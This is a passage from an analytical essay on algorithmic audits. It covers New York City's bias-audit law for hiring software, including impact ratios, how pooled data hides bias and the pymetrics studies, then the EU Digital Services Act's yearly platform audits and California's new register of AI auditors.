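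The Participation Council objected to scoring applicants at all, so these tests did not address its objection, and a fairer model would not have either. The council could only advise, which left the city free to treat a complaint about the project's purpose as a request to remove some variables.

### Forecasting harm and checking a finished year

Financial auditors seldom have to predict much, because the accounts cover a year that is over, though they do have to judge, for example, whether a company can survive the next twelve months. When accountants examine a profit forecast, they give only limited assurance about its assumptions and warn that the actual results will probably differ. Impact assessors face the same difficulty, because the outcomes that would test their assessment haven't happened yet.

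Checking afterwards gives better evidence, but it comes too late for some of the people affected. A company can correct its accounts and repay investors. The Dutch government has paid compensation to parents in the childcare scandal, but it cannot give them back the years they spent in debt. That is a good reason to assess such systems in advance, even if the forecasts are often wrong.

A forecast is also more useful if somebody can check it later. Amsterdam had committed itself to fewer investigations, more errors found and an even spread of wrongful flags. These results were measurable, so the pilot could prove the city wrong. A Canadian score of 53 per cent contains no measurable prediction. The directive does require departments to monitor outcomes, but a department could record hundreds of wrongful refusals without contradicting its published assessment.

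## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish figures on how their software has treated applicants so far, whereas under Canada's directive, officials forecast what a system will do. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use certain tools to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

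The city council passed the law in November 2021, to take effect at the start of 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, published two drafts of the detailed rules before the final version. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give a score, classification or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's rules define that phrase narrowly, although its wording could cover almost any scoring tool. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

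An employer needs an audit if it gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, and a recruiter's rating and a written test 30 per cent each. It doesn't need one if all three have equal weight, unless the score can overrule the other two. The software and its effect on applicants might be almost the same in both cases.

The first draft of the rules, from September 2022, also covered software that an employer used to "modify" a conclusion, but the final version kept only "overrule". The department also widened the scope by dropping the draft's condition that developers had refined the model using cross-validation or separate training and testing data.

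### What an employer must do

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary must give the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and impact ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose race or sex the auditor did not know. Applicants who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice that the employer will use the tool, with instructions for requesting an alternative. The employer doesn't have to provide one, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a "right to opt out".

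The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so an employer that ran one unaudited tool for a year could owe up to $546,500, plus fines for missing notices. The law does not fine the vendor that built the software, even though most employers lease their tools and cannot inspect how they work.

The September 2022 draft disqualified an auditor only for helping to use or develop the tool. The final rules also exclude anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But an auditor can take a fee from the company whose tool it examines. These are second-party audits by the definitions used here, though Wright and colleagues call them third-party. The ban on working for the employer or vendor applies only during the audit, so an auditor could join the vendor the day after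 it ends, without the one-year wait that applies in financial auditing.

### The impact ratio

The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Auditors must calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

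Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the guideline a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio does not prove that an employer broke the law. Federal backing for the rule weakened in 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on adverse impact.

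The city's law sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3, provided it publishes the figure on its website. In DCWP's example of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and the rules do not suggest that the employer should do anything about it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different agency has to enforce them.

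A ratio alone also can't show whether a gap is due to chance. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap of 10 percentage points is within the margin of error, as in the outside tests described earlier. The summary must include the number of applicants, so a reader could calculate the margin, but the city does not require the auditor to calculate it.

For tools that give a score rather than a yes or no, the auditor instead finds the median score and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This method can miss serious bias when an employer takes only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the actual selection rates are 16 per cent for men and 4 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.25.

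### How pooling hides bias

An auditor can also miss bias by adding together figures for different jobs. In this invented example, an employer uses one tool to fill two roles:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role one | 50 of 100 = 50% | 140 of 400 = 35% | 0.70 |
| Role two | 80 of 400 = 20% | 14 of 100 = 14% | 0.70 |
| Both roles | 130 of 500 = 26% | 154 of 500 = 31% | 1.18 |

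Women do worse than men in both roles, with an impact ratio below 0.8 in each. In the pooled figures they appear to do better than men, because most women applied for the role that was easier to get. The auditor would report an impact ratio of 0.84 for men, which is above 0.8, and a reader would see no sign of a problem for women.

The city's rules allow an audit to pool records from several employers. In their main example, a vendor gives the auditor these records, and the auditor combines them into a single set of ratios. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records, but the rules set no minimum share, so its applicants could make up a tiny fraction of the total.

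### Two examinations of pymetrics

The best evidence on pooling comes from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants who played like the employees.

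Pymetrics had volunteered for an audit before the city passed its law. Christo Wilson, Alan Mislove and colleagues published the results in 2021 as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Wilson and Mislove had gone to court for the freedom to test hiring websites covertly, but this time the company cooperated. Pymetrics paid for the study, and some of its staff were co-authors. The researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained each one to avoid adverse impact. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) point out that such an audit cannot show what happens once employers use the models on real applicants.

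Bommasani and colleagues, some of them at Stanford, obtained those outcomes from Pymetrics, which gave them records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records ran from December 2018 to December 2022. Under their agreement, the company could not edit or veto their findings.

They first pooled the data from all positions, as a pymetrics study had done, and found no ratio below 0.8. Then they tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so they also applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5 per cent of the positions flagged.

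| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Impact ratio, pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the tool had treated the group like the most-selected one there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

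Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports the figures in the fourth row as shares of applicants, but the actual shares of applicants are higher, at 31 and 19 per cent. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham to imagine a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Pooling the results would cancel out the two biases. In the invented example above, women are at a disadvantage in both roles and the pooled figures still don't show it, so auditors cannot avoid the problem just by checking that a tool treats similar jobs alike.

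The 2021 audit and the later study don't necessarily conflict, because a model can meet a constraint with the data its makers used but not with data from the people who apply. The 2021 auditors examined how pymetrics built its models, and a reader could easily have mistaken their findings for evidence of how the models treated applicants.

The new study also has limits. About 60 per cent of applicants had not given their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people had. They expect this to make their figures too low, but it could also distort them if people who state their race differ from those who don't. Some of the hiring took place outside the United States, where the four-fifths guideline has no legal force. The researchers could not tell whether the games picked good workers, which would matter to an employer's legal defence. The records end before the city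 began enforcing its law, so although the study shows a weakness in a method the law allows, it did not test any audit done under the law.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that the software rejected some people for every position they applied to, a harm that no audit of a single employer could reveal. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the overall average of 41.8 per cent, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also gave lower figures than they observed. In the CV experiment by Kline and colleagues, where more than 100 companies made their own decisions, they found that rejections were no more clustered than chance would predict. One likely reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused each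 person's game results for 330 days, so playing badly once could count against someone at several employers.

### How many employers publish an audit

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The 95 per cent of employers for which the students found no report were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software doesn't influence hiring decisions enough for the law to apply. It might have sent notices by email or put the report where the students didn't find it. Or it might have had an audit done, disliked the results and kept them private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count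 the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

Two employers can use the same tool and only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Nobody outside the company can check that description. Employers also have a reason to choose a description that exempts them from the audit, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, and the city offers no protection against such a lawsuit.

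This choice could explain why the early reports looked so good, with 96 per cent of their impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse figures may not have published them, although the tools may also have been fair.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest collection of audit reports. Some of the team work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger rules on hiring software, and another member, Danaé Metaxa, co-wrote *Auditing AI*. The team spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published a report.

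In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is much higher than the earlier figure of 4 per cent because it counts audits rather than individual ratios, and an audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56 per cent.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants were the majority. In a hypothetical case, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 of 150 and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be 60 per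 cent, higher than the men's 50 per cent.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which seems a better guide to how uncertain the results are.

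Readers could learn nothing about the tool from some of the audits. The rules let auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and about one in six reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will look fair whatever the real software does. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

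JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports seem to share results from the same analysis. This may be legitimate pooling, but someone applying to JetBlue could not tell how many of the people in the figures had applied there. More than half of the audits also contained ratios above 1, which are impossible under the city's definition. These ratios appeared because the auditor had not compared each group with the most-selected one.

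Audit firms often struggled to get the data they thought they needed, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of interviews by Groves and colleagues. The firms also worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors choose flattering data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law lets the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For instance, an auditor may leave out some periods of data as long as the report discloses this.

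### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

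Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The companies had therefore at least tried to comply. Neither the department's count nor the Comptroller's indicates how many employers should have published an audit but did not.

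DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received few. The Comptroller's staff tested how the city's helpline handled complaints, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, applicants would have little to report, because they rarely know whether software scored them or how much the score counted.

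The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the city's technology office and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had listed. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but seldom used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought it lacked that power.

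It is unclear how many of these promises the department has kept. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they finished their study, and the Comptroller found that the few actions the department had taken lacked detail and follow-up.

Rejected applicants have turned to the courts. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying he had been turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools. The judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can apply to Workday even though it was screening applicants for its clients. In June 2026, the judge was considering claims under California law. Unlike New York's law, a lawsuit can hold the vendor responsible and force it to hand over records.

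### Is the audit a ritual?

Michael Power's phrase "rituals of verification" fits some of these audits. A report based on random numbers meets a formal requirement and may reassure a reader who doesn't look closely. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that gave passing results even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no published audit in which that firm gave a failing result.

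DCWP had hardly looked for non-compliance, so its defence that it has no evidence of a widespread problem is weak. Its point about resources is fairer, because checking how much thousands of employers rely on their hiring software would take many inspectors.

Firms that sell the audits mostly argue for better rules. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) present the law as a minimum set of tests that other cities could improve on, and list problems with its data requirements and its treatment of demographic groups. Their company, Eticas, sells software for complying with the law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), also by people in the audit business, borrows from accountancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite it when arguing that a financial auditor must reach a verdict, whereas New York's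 auditors need only report numbers. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, which audited the HireVue tools, expect clearer requirements if the city keeps its promises. All these firms would gain from stricter enforcement, though the gaps they describe may still be real.

"Ritual" seems too harsh for the law as a whole. Power described audits that reassure people, but a report with a ratio below 0.8 offers little reassurance. Outsiders also found the missing data, the random scores and the impossible ratios only because employers had published their figures. The larger failings are that so few employers publish anything and that a bad result has no direct consequence under the law.

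### Who decides whether an audit is due

An American company listed on a stock exchange has to publish audited accounts every year. Its managers can't avoid the audit by reclassifying the company; they would have to take it off the public market. Anyone can check whether a company is listed and whether it has filed its accounts with the SEC. If the accounts are missing, investors know something is wrong, and the SEC and the exchange can act without waiting for a complaint.

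In New York City, whether an employer must audit its hiring software depends on how much weight it gives the software's score, which only the employer knows. An applicant who finds no audit report therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or did not need an audit. Larger fines would not change this, because the city would still have to find out which employers were required to audit.

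Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep all the reports on a public website. This would make late or missing renewals easy to spot, but it would not catch an employer that decides its tool falls outside the law and never registers. To catch such employers, the duty would have to depend on something an outsider can verify, such as whether the employer has bought screening software.

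## The European Union's yearly audits of large online platforms

The European Union keeps a public list of the online services that must be audited, so no company can quietly decide that the duty doesn't apply to it. In New York, by contrast, only the employer knows whether its hiring software needs an audit. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, the European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. Amazon and Zalando sued to get off the list, but both lost and have appealed.

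In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the services that must be audited each year (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A service's first audit period starts four months after designation, and the report is due within a year of that start, so their first reports should be ready by about December 2027.

Unlike New York's auditors, Europe's must reach a verdict on whether the platform obeyed the law.

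### An audit built on accountancy

Article 37 of the Act sets out who may do the audit, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how. Much of both comes from financial auditing:

| Financial audit | Platform audit |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The same level, for every duty the auditor judges |
| Inherent, control and detection risk | The same three risks, assessed for each duty |
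| Materiality | A threshold the auditor sets, in numbers or in words |
| EU limit of ten years, in most cases, before a listed company changes its audit firm | A limit of ten consecutive years |
| Ban on certain other work for the client | No related consultancy for 12 months before and after the audit |
| Clean, qualified or adverse opinion, or a disclaimer | Positive, positive with comments or negative, or an explanation of why the auditor could not conclude |

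The platform chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a second-party audit by the definitions used here. The Counter Extremism Project (2021), a campaign group, asked in its comments on the draft law for auditing to be separated from consulting, so that firms would not be lenient with a client to protect other business. The final Act partly met this request, but a firm may still audit the same company's accounts, as EY does for the parent companies of Facebook and YouTube.

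The forms of opinion resemble those in financial audits but work differently. In a financial audit, an error confined to one part of the accounts leads to a qualified opinion. In the EU's platform audits, the auditor judges dozens of duties separately, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A "positive with comments" result still means that the platform complied.

A platform that gets anything other than a positive opinion has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It must either adopt them or explain why not and describe what it will do instead. It then publishes the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. The auditor can't force it to change anything, but the Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

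### What EY checked at YouTube

Some of the Act's most important duties are also its vaguest. Article 34 requires platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks from recommender systems, which choose what each user sees next. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental health. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

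EY audited YouTube in the first round of audits, published at the end of 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes the audit. EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasons behind YouTube's scores for the probability and severity of each risk. It examined the recommender system's documentation and code, and found that the main parameters matched what YouTube tells the public. It also read YouTube's reasoning about people who deliberately manipulate the service, and judged that YouTube had "appropriately identified and assessed" how they affect the risks.

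EY read the code, which most outside researchers never get to do, but none of these steps could show whether the software leads a teenager who watches a few sad videos to hundreds more. EY could have checked this by running test accounts and recording what YouTube recommended. Holznagel saw no sign that auditors had done any broad testing of this sort. The European Commission's rules suggest simulated environments, scraping and adversarial tests, but require tests of a platform's compliance only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts" or considers them necessary. Holznagel seems right to argue that any auditor should have had such doubts after years of research, press reports and whistleblowing about recommender systems.

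EY evidently passed YouTube on these duties, with or without comments. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025), X was the only platform to get a negative conclusion on them in the first round, and YouTube was not among the four for which auditors declined to conclude. Yet EY stated near the front of its YouTube report that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn.

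EY's statements were technically consistent. It gave assurance that YouTube had followed a proper process for assessing its recommender system, but gave none about the system itself, which is what a parent or regulator would mostly want to know about.

### Compliance by the platform's own definition

EY agreed with Meta in writing that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation. In its Facebook report, EY left Meta to define ambiguous terms. EY used the text of the Act verbatim as its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions of terms where Meta had them.

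The Act, for instance, requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. If an auditor picks 60 complaints at random and finds that Facebook answered them all within 72 hours, the auditor can be fairly confident, by the same reasoning as for a sample of debts, that fewer than 5 per cent of all answers are late. But if the proper limit were 24 hours and half of the 60 answers took two days, the same sample would show a serious breach.

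Holznagel objects that auditors who work this way test whether a platform meets its own standards. The audit firms have a better defence than this suggests, because the European Commission told auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If a platform meets its benchmark but the auditor has reservations about the benchmark, the rules call for an opinion of "positive with comments". Holznagel reads these passages as covering only the choice of measurements, since the Act requires an audit of compliance with the Act. That may be the better legal reading, but the Commission's wording encouraged auditors to treat the platform's benchmarks as the standard for compliance.

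Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people who chose this feed to the profiled one, which users could check by closing and reopening the app. EY raised no objection because its criteria did not cover whether the choice had to last. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make it last for Dutch users.

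### The rounds so far

EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits in 2024. A year later only X and AliExpress had changed firms. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) has the fullest comparison of the two rounds, though KPMG is comparing its own work with its competitors':

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
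| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Negative conclusions, as a share of all conclusions on single duties | 11% | 6% |

Two more services, Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025.

The fall from 11 to 6 per cent probably reflects some real improvement, but it is hard to tell how much. The percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so a platform can improve the average by hiring a firm that reaches conclusions on fewer duties. Four of the services were also new in 2025. Wikipedia went from being the only service with no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them. This may be partly due to how the conclusions were counted, because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the Act and KPMG applied each verdict to every duty within the article.

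Platforms seem to have fixed some problems. In 2024, between 13 and 25 per cent of conclusions on the duties to explain recommender systems were negative. In 2025 none were, and KPMG reports that platforms now disclose the main parameters, but often without enough detail on how much weight each one has. Negative conclusions on manipulative design fell from about 26 per cent to 5 per cent. KPMG found little evidence on whether fixes to content moderation would last.

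The 2025 results for four duties show where auditors were willing to fail a platform:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided, promptly and with ways to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Explain the recommender system's main parameters | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
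| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors failed nearly half the platforms on their decision notices, but only two of 23 on reducing risks to society, which is a far harder task. This is probably because breaches of the notice rules are easier to recognise. An auditor can open a sample of notices and check whether each one arrived on time and mentioned an appeal. It is also possible, but less likely, that platforms are better at protecting elections than at sending notices.

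Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the 2026 round in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December, when it was still incomplete, so there are no totals to compare. The consultancy FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that age checks would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites.

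Most companies now measure their child protection against guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. These call for age verification for high-risk content, and for the microphone, camera and location tracking to be off by default on children's accounts. The guidelines aren't binding, but an auditor can tell whether a microphone is off much more easily than whether a level of safety is "high".

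### Silence during investigations

When auditors declined to reach a conclusion, it was mostly because the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook for this reason, and KPMG gave none on six at TikTok. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. The firms argue that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

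The argument about evidence is weak because EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully, so EY had what it needed to form its own view. An auditor of company accounts cannot normally withhold an opinion just because the SEC is investigating the client, and the Digital Services Act contains no exception for investigations either.

FTI, which audited X in the first round, ignored the guidance and gave X negative conclusions on systemic risk although the Commission had opened proceedings in December 2023. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks, and that X could not produce a separate assessment of data risks it claimed to have done. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had counted this purely as a safeguard, without considering that leaving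 the posts up might create risks. Most of these criticisms concern missing analysis, so even the toughest auditor of the round said little about what X's software did to its users.

X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the investigation and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. By KPMG's account, every conclusion BDO reached was positive, with or without comments. Yet BDO's overall opinion on X was negative because of the number of investigations, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. BDO's negative opinion is hard to explain, because the Commission's rules call for one only if at least one conclusion is negative.

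The Commission has since acted against several of these platforms. It fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. In November 2026, it accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials described this as their first direct challenge to a recommender system built on user engagement (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They said TikTok had named some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. TikTok can still contest the findings.

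KPMG had audited both companies in 2024 but declined to conclude on how either handled systemic risk, so these cases can't show whether auditors judge platforms well. The cases also show how slow the Commission can be. It opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach even a preliminary view of the feed.

### The argument over the accounting firms

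Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann predicted some of this in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), before the first reports came out. They warned that traditional audit firms would take over the new market and standardise the work, and that more ambitious methods from research might then disappear or get lost among subcontractors and tight deadlines. Other firms also see a market. Grant Thornton's sales page, *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, offers "assurance that makes each audit cycle easier".

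The European Commission presents the audits as one of several sources that help it supervise platforms, so on its view they do not have to settle whether a platform is safe. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how regulators searched the first reports for recurring risks. The reports also reveal rules that platforms had not made public. Facebook, for example, blocks a user who posts illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then for 24 hours. The accounting firms can also argue that they know how to test a company's controls and document the results, and that an auditor who invented an interpretation of the law would not be providing assurance.

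The first two rounds of audits mostly support Terzis and colleagues, at least on the reliance on paperwork and the platforms' own definitions. But using a different kind of firm as auditor would not solve every problem, because the audit still starts from the platform's own risk assessment. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), by the civil society group ECNL, concludes that these assessments are unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their current form.

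### Researchers' right to data

Under Article 40, outside researchers can also apply to the national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can store the data securely and need it to study systemic risks. If the regulator approves, the platform must hand over the data, though it has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, for example to protect trade secrets. Researchers don't need this approval for data that is already public, which a separate provision covers.

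Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data only since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The Commission has set up a portal for applications, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, but there seems to be no published count of how many have succeeded. The 2025 audits came too early to test this process. Auditors gave no negative conclusions on Article 40, but KPMG notes that platforms had received no requests for internal data in the period, so auditors could check only whether procedures existed. On access to public data, they reached no conclusion for about a quarter of platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

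Researchers have less access than auditors, who can ask for any data the audit requires, but researchers do not have to issue a verdict on the platform. They can report that a feed showed certain users twice as many videos about self-harm and leave others to decide whether that breaks the law.

### When an opinion is possible

An auditor's formal conclusion is useful to people who cannot check the matter themselves only if another competent auditor would probably reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Accounting rules make such agreement likely for most items in a set of accounts, though less so for estimates. Parts of the Digital Services Act are also precise enough to make it likely, such as the requirement that platforms keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. In 2025, auditors gave 87 per cent of platforms a plain positive conclusion on that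 requirement.

The duty to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" is different. FTI showed that an auditor can reach a conclusion on it, but its verdict on X rested on its own view of what a proper assessment contains, and X could reply that the Commission might see it differently. Giving reasonable assurance on such a verdict makes it sound firmer than it is. The Commission can reduce the problem by issuing guidelines, as it did on protecting children, but it can hardly write them for every risk to society.

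Accountants offer another service, called agreed-upon procedures, that might suit the vague duties better. The accountant carries out a fixed list of tests and reports the result of each, without giving an opinion. At TikTok, an auditor could run 1,000 accounts that linger on sad videos and publish what share of the videos in their feeds were sad after a week. People might disagree about whether 30 per cent is too much, but they would have the figure. TikTok would have a motive to tune its feed to the test, as Volkswagen did with its engines, so the auditor would have to keep the accounts secret and change them every year.

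## California's register of AI auditors and the case for copying accountancy

The firms that audit Europe's platforms are mostly accounting firms. The state licenses them, regulators inspect their audits of company accounts, and investors can sometimes sue them over bad work. Most other algorithm auditors work without any of these checks. In New York City, a firm can sell employers bias audits without showing that its staff know any statistics.

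On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed AB 1405, which will create a public register of AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state Assembly, wrote the bill.

### What the law requires

California's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The law defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs for its AI to comply with state law. One example would be a check on whether a large developer follows the safety framework that a 2025 California law requires it to publish.

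The register probably won't affect researchers like those who tested face software and Facebook's advertisements, because they examined what the systems did rather than the companies' controls. If it did, companies could report unregistered critics to the state.

To register, an auditor pays a yearly fee and supplies contact details, a list of the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds and a description of up to 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies. It doesn't have to hold a certificate or pass an exam. The agency will publish each entry beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement. An accountant, by contrast, must study, pass exams and gain supervised experience before California grants a licence.

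The independence rules go further than New York's in some respects. An auditor must decline an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. An ordinary fee does not count as such a relationship. The auditor may not audit a system or process that it helped design, build or run. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. A firm also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter being audited.

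The auditor's report must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest repairs where appropriate. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit met the law's requirements, and keeps the supporting documents for at least ten years. The report goes to the client. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so many of those who rely on the audit may never see it.

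The agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint. A violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the state's Attorney General, but the auditor first gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law sets no fines of its own and doesn't provide for routine inspections.

Relying on complaints worked badly in New York because applicants rarely know that software has scored them. In California, the most useful complaints would probably come from audit firms' employees, who see how the work is done. The law forbids firms to silence or punish employees who report violations to the state, and the complaints system would be of little use without that protection.

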